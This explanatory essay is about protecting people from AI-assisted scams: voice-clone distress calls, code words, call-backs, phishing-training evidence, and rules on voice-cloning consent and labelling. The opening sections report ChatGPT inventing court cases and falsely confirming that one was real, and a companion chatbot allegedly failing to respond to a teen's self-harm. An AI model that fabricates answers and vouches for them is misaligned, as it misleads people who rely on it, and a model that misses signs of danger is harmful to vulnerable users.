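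The best-known case of harm involving a companion chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. A notice in the app reminded users that the characters' words were made up. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging among other things that the service didn't respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle her case and several brought by other families, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Reminding users that the characters aren't real is the usual remedy for deception, but it didn't provide a person who would notice that he was in danger.

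Most teenagers already know that a chatbot is a machine, so a parent can't fix this by telling them. It would be more useful to say plainly that there may be nobody reading their messages, and to agree on a person they can contact at any hour.

### Confident answers

Confidence is a fairly good sign of knowledge in people, because bluffing is risky. A doctor who invents a dosage can lose her licence, and a friend who makes up directions will be blamed later. A chatbot faces no such consequences, and it can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one unless its developers have trained it to flag uncertain answers.

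For example, suppose a human adviser knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and bluffs on one in 20 of the others. She gives 62 confident answers, of which 60 (97%) are right. A chatbot can answer 80 of the questions correctly but gives confident wrong answers to half of the rest. It gives 90 confident answers, of which 80 (89%) are right. The adviser is 20 times as likely to answer confidently when she knows the answer as when she doesn't. For the chatbot, this likelihood ratio is only 2.

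The chatbot in this example gives 20 more correct answers than the human adviser, but it is also wrong more than three times as often when it sounds sure. It would still be the better choice for someone planning a holiday, who can live with a few mistakes. For a question about mixing two medicines, an honest "I don't know" from the human adviser is better than a guess.

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca, and the resulting brief cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that the case was real. He told the judge that he hadn't realised the program could make up cases. That would have been a reasonable assumption about a human assistant, who would have needed hours to forge the judgments and would have expected to be fired for it.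 The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Unlike asking ChatGPT again, searching for the case names in a legal database would have been an independent check, and it would have exposed the error in minutes.

An AI adviser can still be more reliable than a human one. Given how well an AI model spotted phishing in Heiding's test, someone unsure about an email would probably do better to paste it into a good chatbot than to ask a colleague. The chatbot's answer deserves trust here because researchers have measured how often such models identify phishing correctly. A chatbot may sound just as sure about a rare illness or a local bylaw, even though its accuracy on those subjects may never have been tested.

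## Checks that do not depend on how someone sounds, looks or writes

AI can copy a daughter's voice, a manager's face or a bank's prose, but the copy doesn't let an impostor answer the daughter's phone or log in as the manager. The most dependable checks rely on something an impostor lacks, such as a secret, control of a separate channel, or a second person's approval. In computer security, a "zero trust" network treats every login as hostile until the user proves otherwise, and *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends treating whatever people see or hear on a call the same way.

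Nobody can treat every call that way. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent-living facility in the north-eastern United States. Some ignored all unknown callers, on the advice of younger relatives, and missed urgent medical messages. Others planned to test any caller who seemed suspicious, but a good voice clone may not. It makes more sense for the recipient to check whenever a caller asks for money, a password or secrecy, however familiar the voice.

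### Calling back on a saved number

A second-channel check confirms a request by a separate route that the recipient chooses. When a relative calls to ask for money, the recipient hangs up and calls the number they had already saved. To check a call from a bank, they can use the number on their card. In the UK, the Friends Against Scams campaign tells people to dial 159, which connects them to their bank.

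A familiar number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling, because the caller's side supplies the number and can supply a false one. If a scammer supplies a daughter's number, the recipient's phone matches it to a contact and shows her name. Some phone companies vouch for callers' numbers through a system called STIR/SHAKEN. But *CallShield* (2026), a paper on proving who is calling, points out that the system relies on internet-based telephone equipment and that not every network uses it. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person in each pair received a scam call in the other's cloned voice and from the other's number. The combination was highly persuasive, although 14 people are too few to show how often it would work.

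A fraudster who displays the daughter's number doesn't receive calls made to it, so ringing her back gets round both the faked number and the cloned voice. This is why fraudsters forbid their victims to hang up, as Del Mastro's caller did. According to a BBC article reposted on the forum Expat Indo, a man spent 20 minutes telling a mother that he had murdered her son's friend and would kill her son John too unless she brought $7,500 to a Walmart car park. Before she paid, John's brother reached John, who was at a football game.

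Friends Against Scams also advises waiting a few minutes before calling back. On older landlines, a call could stay connected until the caller hung up, so a fraudster could stay on the line, play a dialling tone and "answer" as the bank. Using a different phone avoids this.

Calling back fails if the fraudster has already got the victim to change the number in their contacts. Eden's *Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code* quotes a typical opening: "I've broken my phone - this is my new number." CommBank's *Aussies are learning what could help protect them from scams* recommends always trying the old saved number first. Businesses face the same problem when a fake invoice carries a fake phone number. Occasionally even the old number reaches the criminal, because they have the relative's phone or have persuaded the phone company to move the number to another SIM card.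 Calling a second relative helps in that case.

A parent who calls a daughter to check a distress call often gets no answer. Suppose the daughter picks up 60% of the time when she is safe and 10% of the time when she is in real trouble. No answer is then 2.25 times as likely in a real emergency (90% against 40%). If one in 100 such distress calls is genuine, no answer raises the probability of a real emergency only to about 2%. A parent who can't get through should try the daughter's workplace, her friends or the police before paying anyone.

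### A family code word

A family can agree on a secret code word in advance, preferably in person, and a relative who rings in trouble has to say it. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends one, as the digital-rights group EFF did when voice clones were newer. The word should be easy to remember and hard to guess. The BBC article suggests an inside joke, which is better than a pet or street name that appears on social media.

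Suppose a real relative recalls the word 70% of the time and an impostor guesses it 1% of the time. A correct word has a likelihood ratio of 70. A wrong answer has a ratio of about 0.3, because 30% of real relatives and 99% of impostors would give one. The table applies both ratios to three starting beliefs.

| Chance the caller is genuine, before asking | After a correct word | After a wrong word |
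|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 3% |
| 50% | 99% | 23% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 55% |

A mother who knows that her daughter is travelling and often borrows phones might start out about 80% sure that a caller claiming to be her daughter is genuine. If she hung up on everyone who forgot the agreed word and did nothing more, she would hang up on her daughter more often than on a fraudster. A wrong answer is a reason to call back, and a fraud specialist gives the same advice in AARP, the magazine of an American organisation for older people. Someone who starts out only 10% sure should still call back before sending a large sum, even if the caller gives the correct word.

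The 70% is a guess, and fear could make it much lower. If only 40% of real relatives remembered the word, a correct answer would still have a ratio of 40, but a wrong answer would have a ratio of 0.6, so the listener would learn very little from it.

Exposing the code word does more damage. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) mentions eavesdroppers and friends who give the word away. The listener can also reveal it by asking, "Is it pineapple?" An impostor who knows the word always gets it right, while real relatives sometimes forget it. With the earlier numbers, the ratio for a correct word falls to 0.7, so a correct word becomes slight evidence against the caller. A family should therefore replace the word whenever someone has used it on a call that others could have heard.

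A fraudster can also ask for the word, claiming to be checking who has answered. NeuroLogica Blog (2026) passes on a version with a code word and a separate response word, so each person can test the other. This can also fail, because a fraudster who hears the mother's code word can ring the daughter, say it, and collect the response. The family should change both words after any suspicious call.

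Code words suit people who can't use some other checks. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind people and people with low vision prove their identity, describes a participant whose family adopted code words after older people she knew received fake emergency calls. She couldn't have inspected a face on a video call. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests code words for colleagues too. Code words are of little use to a relative with dementia, who would need someone else to call back.

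### Codes that change every 30 seconds

Eden proposes replacing the word with the kind of six-digit codes that people use to sign in to websites. Everyone in the family scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, which stores a shared secret. Each phone combines the secret with the current time to produce the same six digits, which change every 30 seconds. On a call, one person reads out half the digits and the other reads out the rest, to show each other that they both have the secret. An impostor has a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing three digits, and an eavesdropper learns a code that soon expires.

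Because the whole family shares one secret, anyone who steals and unlocks one relative's phone can pass as any of them. *Pairwise Authentication of Humans* (Schneier, 2025) describes a version that two people set up together at the same computer, so a stolen phone exposes only its owner's pairings. In *CallShield*, the phones do the checking over the call's own audio. The caller's phone uses a secret key to answer a challenge from the other phone, without sending the key.

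All these codes depend on the caller having the right phone. Someone ringing from a police station, or from a stranger's mobile after a robbery, probably won't have it, and these are the emergencies that scammers like to invent. If only 40% of genuine emergency callers had the app to hand, a missing code would be as weak a sign of fraud as a forgotten word was in the last example. *Practical advice for secure virtual communication* suggests writing secret phrases on a tiny piece of paper and hiding it in jewellery, but a robber could take the jewellery too.

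Codes that change don't stop a relay attack. While a fraudster posing as the daughter talks to the mother, an accomplice can call the daughter in the mother's cloned voice, ask for the first three digits and pass them on to the fraudster. The daughter can prevent this by refusing to read out a code on a call she didn't make.

### Personal questions

A family with no code word can ask about something only the real relative would know. One woman in LaRubbio's groups took a call from a young man who called her "grandma" and acted surprised that she didn't know his name. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. This worked because she didn't give him a name to use. The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING*, a British guide, warns people never to prompt a caller with personal information, which rules out questions like "Is that you, Tom?"

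Many of the obvious questions for checking identity are useless because the answers are online. Suppose 95% of real grandsons and 1% of strangers can name the family dog. A correct answer is then 95 times as likely from a grandson as from a stranger. If the dog is all over Instagram and 60% of impostors have looked up its name, a correct answer is only about 1.6 times as likely from a grandson. AI has made this kind of research easy, as Heiding's phishing trial showed. Data breaches also expose details that nobody posted. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described how fraudsters used such details, along with coordinated calls and texts, to get money from her boyfriend through Apple Pay.

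A good personal question is about something nobody wrote down, such as what went wrong at a particular Christmas dinner. But the family may have texted about it, and a criminal who has taken over a relative's messaging account can search years of conversations. A real relative may also misremember the dinner. Nobody has measured how often criminals find the answers or relatives get them wrong, so the case for personal questions rests on reasoning and on stories like the grandmother's.

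### A second person and a delay on payments

With two-person approval, one employee enters a payment and another must approve it from a separate login. Suppose each would approve 30% of fraudulent requests. If they judge independently, 9% get through, but if the second simply trusts the first, 30% do. At Arup, an approver who had joined the same video call would have seen the same fake colleagues, so the second person needs a different source of information. For a change of bank details, they could ring the supplier on a number already on file. In CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), only 55% of small businesses said they had cross-checked suppliers' payment details in the previous six months.

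How the requester reacts to a check is also informative. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an invented call in which a "chief executive" asks for a secret transfer and, when the employee wants to confirm it with the finance chief, replies that there's no time. A real chief executive could be impatient, but would not normally resist confirmation through the company's usual channels, so a refusal counts against the caller even if the face and voice are perfect.

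At home, the second person can be a friend. CommBank's *Spotting a scam is only half the battle, new research reveals* found that only 4.7% of scam victims aged 65 and over had spoken to anyone before they realised it was a scam. That figure doesn't measure how well talking works, because it leaves out people whom a friend talked out of paying. CommBank's *A simple conversation could help stop a scam, new CBA research says* (2026) found that, among victims who never told anyone, about a third thought they could handle it, a third saw no need to speak to someone, and a third were too embarrassed. A couple can avoid these obstacles by agreeing beforehand that neither will send more than, say, $500 to a new payee without telling the other.

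Holding a new payment overnight would defeat most distress scams, because a scammer who invents a kidnapping has to get the money before the supposed victim comes home from work. It would do much less against a fraudster who has courted someone for weeks and can wait another day. The delay would also hurt honest people, such as a stranded son who really does need a hotel room tonight.

### Asking a caller to whisper

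Challenge-and-response tests, like the head turns and covered faces that Firc and colleagues tried on video, also exist for voice. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) recorded 100 people performing 20 tasks, such as whispering, speaking through cupped hands and talking over music. They used voice-conversion software, which makes one speaker sound like another, to produce 1.6 million fakes.

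The detection software barely separated fakes from real recordings of normal speech, scoring 0.56 when guessing would score 0.5. It averaged 0.887 on the ten best tasks. Individual tasks varied widely, from 0.97 for cupped hands to 0.51 for clapping. Some tasks were also hard for honest people. Checkers judged that only 43% of attempts to speak while holding the nose followed the instruction.

On a harder selection of recordings, people alone were right 73% of the time and the software alone 88%. When people decided first and the software took over the cases they were unsure of, accuracy was 84.5%.

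These tests become outdated quickly. Six of the nine tasks from *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, published a year earlier, no longer worked against the newer software that Mittal and colleagues used. That software is now several years old, so whispering may not expose a clone today.

Firc and colleagues' complete system, which scores the picture and checks that the person performs each action, let through two of 72 live face swaps and rejected four of 36 genuine people. Passing therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 32, less than half that of the imaginary code word. Because only two attacks succeeded, the true ratio could easily be below 10. The researchers also left out sessions in which someone ran out of time.

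Mittal and colleagues designed their tests mainly for banks, insurers and other organisations that take calls from people they share no secret with. For families, they think simple precautions such as calling back are often enough. A mother can ring her daughter's number more easily than she can ask a sobbing caller to talk through cupped hands and judge the result.

### Logins that need no judgement

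Software can make some of these decisions for people. A password manager stores each password with its website's address, so if an email leads to a fake site with a nearly identical address, the manager doesn't offer the password. A hurried person may still copy it across by hand, but Google's *Our latest scams survey sees changing online security habits* describes a manager that can also stop people from entering a saved password on a dangerous site.

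A passkey replaces the password with a secret held on the user's phone, computer or security key. The device uses the secret to answer a fresh challenge from the website. The browser ties the answer to the address of the site that asked for it, so a fake site can't use it to sign in to the real one. In Bethany's phishing trial, some recipients who checked the email still entered their login details. With a passkey, they would have had no password to type. Six-digit login codes are weaker, because a fake site can ask for the code and use it on the real site within seconds.

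People lose phones, so companies need a way to let them back into their accounts. If that way is a call to a help desk, an impostor can call too, and an employee is again judging a voice. Device-based logins also don't stop fraud when the account's owner is tricked into making the payment, as the finance worker at Arup was.

Banks can identify themselves through an app that the customer logs in to. With CommBank's CallerCheck, a customer who gets a call from someone claiming to be from the bank can ask for a security message in the app. A fraudster with a cloned voice can't send that message, but the customer has to think to ask for it.

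### Who uses these checks, and whether they prevent losses

Most people like the idea of a code word, but few have one. In September 2025, CommBank surveyed 1,988 Australians and found that 74% agreed they should set one up with their loved ones, but only 20% had. *Face Value* (2026), a survey by the security company Malwarebytes of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain and the German-speaking countries, found that 18% had a code word. The company's press release for the same survey (Malwarebytes, 2026) gives 13%, and neither document explains the difference. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people who agreed on a word may no longer remember it.

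There is much less evidence about whether code words work. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no other immediate defence against fake family emergencies, but that was their opinion after one simulated scam. The recorded successes, like John's brother or the grandmother with three grandsons, are anecdotes. No published trial appears to have measured whether code words, call backs or personal questions reduce losses, so the advice to use them rests on reasoning about what impostors lack. That reasoning is strong for calling back, because faking a displayed number does not by itself let an impostor receive calls to it, but weaker for code words, because people have to remember them.

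A fair test of family code words would assign them to some families at random and later place simulated scam calls to all the families, with their consent, much as Bethany's team sent simulated phishing emails. Random assignment matters because people who choose to set up a code word are probably more careful anyway, so comparing their losses with those of other families wouldn't show whether the word helped. The test could also have real relatives call from unfamiliar numbers, to measure how often they forget the word and how often their families turn them away.

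## Whether teaching people to spot AI works

A mother who rings her daughter back doesn't have to hear anything wrong with a cloned voice, but if she relies on lessons in spotting fakes, she has to tell the clone from her daughter during the call. The lessons can make her better at telling them apart, or just more likely to call any voice fake. She will catch more clones either way, so a course judged only by how many fakes people catch may have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling real voices from fake ones.

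### Separating skill from suspicion

Psychologists separate the two by counting two kinds of answer. A hit is a fake that someone calls fake. A false alarm is a real recording, face or email that they call fake. Their skill, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The z function turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. People who label real items "fake" as often as they label fake ones "fake" have a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are. A negative d′ means they label real items "fake" more often than fake ones.

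Suppose people call 60% of fakes and 30% of real recordings fake before a course. Since z(60%) is 0.253 and z(30%) is −0.524, their d′ is about 0.78. After the course they call 75% of fakes and 45% of real recordings fake, so their d′ is 0.674 + 0.126, or 0.80. They have become much more suspicious but hardly better at telling fakes from real recordings. The course's provider could truthfully advertise a 15-point rise in detection, but on a test with equal numbers of real and fake recordings these people would score 65% both before and after it.

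Fakes are much rarer on the phone than in a test. If 10 calls in 1,000 were fake, the course would help these people catch an average of 7.5 of them instead of 6, but they would also doubt about 446 genuine calls instead of 297. That trade-off is terrible if they hang up on everyone they doubt, but tolerable if they only ring back.

### Practice with voices and faces

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested whether a short lesson helped 529 people detect fake speech in English or Mandarin. Half of them heard five labelled fakes before the test, which raised their accuracy, weighted by confidence, by 3.8 percentage points. People who judged one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes and called 32% of the real clips fake. They did not improve over the 20 clips, probably because nobody told them which answers were right. The fakes came from software that was already old in 2023,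 so the test was easier than a modern one would be.

Feedback helps people spot AI-generated speech a little. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips were real or AI-generated and saw the right answer after each one. About half the clips came from 138 speech generators. Accuracy was 67% in people's first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. It stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may not be learning, since most players quit early and those who stayed may have been better from the start.

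Training people to spot AI-made faces has produced a clearer gain in skill, although ordinary people started out very poor at it. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of instruction. They pointed out flaws in six AI-made faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then set ten practice questions with feedback. Untrained people caught 31% of the AI faces, and a separate group who had taken the lesson caught 51%.

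Some of that rise came from trained people being more willing to call any face fake. But their d′, a measure of how well they told AI faces from real ones, also rose, from −0.49 to −0.07. Untrained people had found AI faces more convincing than real ones, and the lesson brought them up to about chance. In a second experiment, people saw one real face and one AI face and had to pick the AI one, so general suspicion couldn't help them. Ordinary people picked correctly 42% of the time without the lesson and 48% with it.

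The lesson was more useful to "super-recognisers", people who score far above average on face-recognition tests. Their d′ rose from 0.02 to 0.74, and they caught 64% of the AI faces. An organisation that checks identity photographs could reasonably hire and train such people, but a family can't. The lesson also relied on flaws that are disappearing. The faces came from StyleGAN3, an older generator, and Guo and colleagues found no malformed teeth in images from the newest ones.

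*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on AI-made images with no lesson, in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. People read written tips, saw the same tips with example images, played a spotting game, practised with feedback, or learned how the software makes images. The lessons improved people's ability to recognise fakes by up to 13 points without reducing their trust in real images. Earlier lessons had often improved recognition but also reduced trust, so the researchers measured the two separately. This is the best evidence here that teaching can add skill, but it only covers still images that people could take their time over, after being asked whether they were real or fake.

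### Phishing lessons at work

Researchers have tested phishing lessons on far more people, because many employers already send their staff simulated phishing emails. Those who click the link usually land on a page explaining what they missed.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The researchers randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee about one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different lessons when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error page. Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of the untrained group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked, a gap of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences between the emails, the researchers estimated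 a relative reduction of 9.5%.

The effect of training is real but tiny compared with the differences between emails. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. If an employer sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, the click rate would fall by about 29 points even if nobody had learned anything. So a large drop over time is hard to interpret unless untrained colleagues receive the same emails in the same months.

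*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that simulated emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and adjusted for the month, but they acknowledge that this didn't rule out every other explanation.

One reason for the small effect at the hospital is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. Employees saw a lesson only in months when they clicked, though 56% clicked at least once during the study. The 1.7 points measure what an employer gains by running the programme, and a person who worked through a good lesson might gain more. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left one unfinished, although people who finish lessons may already be more careful. The hospital's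 compulsory annual course showed no benefit, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no significant effect among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. About 10.5% of trained staff clicked a phishing link, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff. The title is a little too confident, because only 462 people went untrained. With so small a group, training could still have cut clicks by two percentage points, so the result doesn't contradict the 1.7-point reduction at the hospital.

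The emails also varied in difficulty. About 7% of people clicked on the easy ones and 15% on the hard ones, which had few visible mistakes and fitted the recipient's work, as AI-written emails increasingly do. Training may have helped against the hard emails, but only about a third of the 462 untrained people received one, so the comparison is based on a small group.

Training can backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month trial that offered members of one group voluntary training if they clicked on a fake phishing email. In that group, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. A later study from the same research group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found small benefits from training, but Ho and colleagues point out that trained staff did no better than staff who only received emails warning of consequences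 for future clicks. The training therefore probably works as a reminder to be careful.

The hospital and financial company counted clicks only on fake emails, so we can't tell whether trained staff also began to ignore genuine ones. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't calculate d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, and even the 1.7 points could reflect greater suspicion rather than better detection. Caution is also a limited defence. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, participants behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because they were poor at telling phishing from genuine email.

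### Teaching people what to do instead

People who are taught a procedure, such as calling back on a saved number, don't have to judge whether a voice or an email seems real. The procedure also stays useful for longer than a tip for spotting fakes, such as looking for a middle tooth in AI-generated faces, which someone might have learned in 2021 but is now obsolete.

Calling back only helps if people do it. Suppose a bank teaches its customers to call back whenever anyone asks them for money, and half of them do. That might stop about half of the frauds, fewer than the 75% that the suspicious listeners caught in the earlier example. But those listeners had the advantage of knowing that some of the recordings were fake. They also doubted 45% of genuine callers, and people who are wrong that often would probably stop acting on their doubts. Calling back delays an honest caller by a minute or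 two.

There is some indirect evidence that lessons about actions do better. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Clicking and then seeing the lesson page raised a person's chance of clicking on the next fake email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The researchers suspect that people felt bolder after a harmless click.

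The effect depended on what the page taught. Pages that pressed people to report suspicious emails, appealed to emotion or offered simple rules of thumb largely removed the effect. Pages that marked up the email to show its warning signs made the effect slightly worse. The comparison of lessons was not randomised, and each campaign had only one page, so other differences between the campaigns could be responsible. Reporting an email is also easier than ringing a relative while a stranger shouts about a kidnapping.

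Reporting also helps in a workplace because one alert employee can protect the others. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 fake emails that drew both clicks and reports, and in nine cases somebody reported the email before anybody clicked. The median lead in those nine was about half an hour, so the security team would have to react quickly, probably with automatic tools. Training every employee to judge emails well is much harder than finding one who does and making the report button easy to press.

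Personal detail seems to weaken this defence. In the survey experiment *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people found phishing emails more convincing when they were more personalised, and those who wouldn't have clicked became less inclined to report them. The researchers recommend training people to verify and report, and telling them plainly that personal details don't prove a message is legitimate, but they did not test such training. A good trial would compare it with a lesson on warning signs and with no lesson. It would also send participants both genuine and fake unusual requests, to detect any rise in false alarms.

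### When people stop believing real recordings

Listeners may be growing more suspicious even without training. Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people still hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but trust real speech less.

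The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. Putting the same percentages into the formula gives a d′ of about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026, so people also got worse at telling real voices from fake ones. Better generators would explain this, since listeners can keep catching the same share of improved fakes only by doubting more real voices. The 2026 game also drew its real clips from different collections, some of which may have sounded stranger. People doubted more than a third of the real clips, so someone who calls home in trouble from a borrowed phone may not be believed.

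Dishonest people can exploit the same doubt by dismissing true evidence as fake, and the benefit they gain is called the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* by telling Americans about real political scandals and then showing some of them a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation. The claim won back more support than apologising or staying silent, and it worked on supporters of different parties. It worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. It didn't reduce general trust in the media.

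The exception for video is reassuring but may not last. The experiments predate the generators whose fakes fooled about half of Shykula's viewers. A politician caught on camera in 2026 can more plausibly claim the footage is fake than one caught in 2022, and people who have just been taught to be suspicious may be readier to believe that claim. Voters can't verify a recording by calling back, but they can look for the original source or other footage of the same event. Geissler and colleagues consider such checks, including searching for earlier copies of an image, effective but too slow to repeat for everything people see.

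### What children learn about driverless cars

Road-safety lessons can likewise teach children to judge a car or try to change how they feel about it. The American motoring organisation AAA published a free lesson plan for grade schools to mark the centenary of its School Safety Patrol, and Waymo (2019) helped to write the module on self-driving cars. According to Business Insider, pupils consider how such cars could reduce unsafe behaviour like texting at the wheel, and the partners hoped the module would also make people less nervous about the technology.

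ABC15's *MADD, SADD, Waymo Team Up To Educate Teens About Road Safety* describes a course for teenagers that Waymo produced with Mothers Against Drunk Driving and Students Against Destructive Decisions. Its videos, discussion prompts and quizzes cover the main dangers on the road and the potential of self-driving cars to reduce them.

Those are reasonable things to teach, and Waymo's injury record gives the optimism some basis. But making a child less nervous about driverless cars is like making a listener less suspicious of voices. The child steps out more readily but is no better at judging whether a particular car will stop. Children need to know what to do when the driver's seat is empty or the person in it isn't driving. Waiting until the cars in every lane have stopped works whether a person or software is driving, and a teacher can explain it without explaining how driverless cars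 work.

Safe Kids Worldwide, a child-safety organisation, has complained that discussions of driverless cars rarely mention children. According to Waymo, it formed an alliance to work on vehicle standards, laws and educational messages.

A quiz would be a poor test of these lessons. Ho and colleagues note that security courses reliably raise scores on security quizzes, but the hospital's staff kept clicking on phishing links. It would be better for researchers to assign school classes to different lessons at random, then watch the children at a practice crossing on a closed road, using a car that hides its driver, like Rothenbücher's, and keeping it a safe distance from them. They would need to count how often children try to cross when the car is going to keep moving, and how often they refuse to cross when it has stopped for them. Both counts are needed because a lesson that only frightened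 children would lower the first but raise the second.

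## What companies, phone networks, banks and lawmakers can be required to do

A scam that uses a faked distress call to a parent depends on several companies. A cloning service copies the voice, a phone network carries the call, and a bank or money-transfer firm sends the payment. Each has information the parent lacks, such as where the call entered the network or whether the receiving account was opened last week. Lawmakers can require the companies to use that information, or make them pay when a fraud succeeds.

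### Consent checks on voice cloning

A voice-cloning service can check that the speaker agreed by asking them to read a displayed sentence aloud and comparing that voice with the recording to be cloned. A fraudster who has only a TikTok clip of the speaker can't supply a recording of them reading the sentence.

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, reported in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six voice cloning services it tried failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the legal right to the voice. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address.

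The other two services did more. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript made the user record a consent statement, which is hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service. That was easy because four competitors only asked users to tick a box. A law requiring every service to verify consent would remove that workaround.

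In October 2026, Arshad still wrote that people could often use cloning tools just by ticking a box, but she relied on the 2025 test, so her article doesn't show whether the four firms have added checks since. Meta bought one of the four, the company behind PlayHT, in 2025.

Consumer Reports argues that voice-cloning products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer-protection laws, and it wants regulators to enforce those laws. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that makes a firm liable if its tool's main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission, but a general cloning service can argue that its main purpose is narration or audio editing.

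European Union law has a stricter model, although for a different harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems intended to make sexual images or audio of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Lawmakers could write a similar duty for voices, requiring any service that clones anyone's voice from an uploaded clip to show what it has done to prevent fraud.

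Open voice-cloning models weaken any rule requiring consent checks, because a fraudster can run one at home and skip the check. A scam compound with hundreds of staff can easily find someone to do this, so the rule would mostly stop people without the skill or patience, such as a vengeful former partner or a small-time fraudster. This would still help, because a familiar voice is better evidence when fewer impostors use clones, but nobody has measured how much consent checks would reduce the use of clones.

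### Watermarks, origin records and labels

A watermark is a pattern that software adds to a picture, sound or text while making it. People don't notice it, but a matching detector can find it. An origin record is information attached to a file, such as which camera or program made it and how it was later edited. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, but a screenshot of the file doesn't include the record.

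Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate content to mark it so that software can detect it, and people who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI was used. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Firms don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August. The European Commission has published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking.

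The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaking the Act's disclosure rules can already bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

Watermarks do little to protect someone on the telephone. A mother can't hear a watermark in a clone of her daughter's voice, so her phone or the network would have to detect it. A fraudster can also choose software that doesn't add one.

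People do see labels on social media, but they may then trust whatever has none. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did a comparison group that saw no warnings. In a second experiment, about sharing headlines, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

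The warnings in those experiments meant that content was false, while an AI label describes how it was made. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label also made people believe headlines less, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or software had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Publishers who follow a labeling rule therefore lose some trust, which gives them a reason not to label.

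Viewers are only partly right to be reassured when a video has no AI label. Suppose that of 100 videos, 50 are real recordings, 45 are harmless AI clips and five are AI clips meant to deceive. A labelling law leads people to label 40 of the harmless clips and none of the deceptive ones. Of the 60 videos without a label, 50 are real, so the chance that an unlabelled video is real rises from 50% to 83%. But the chance that it is meant to deceive also rises, from 5% to about 8%, because all five deceptive clips are among those 60.

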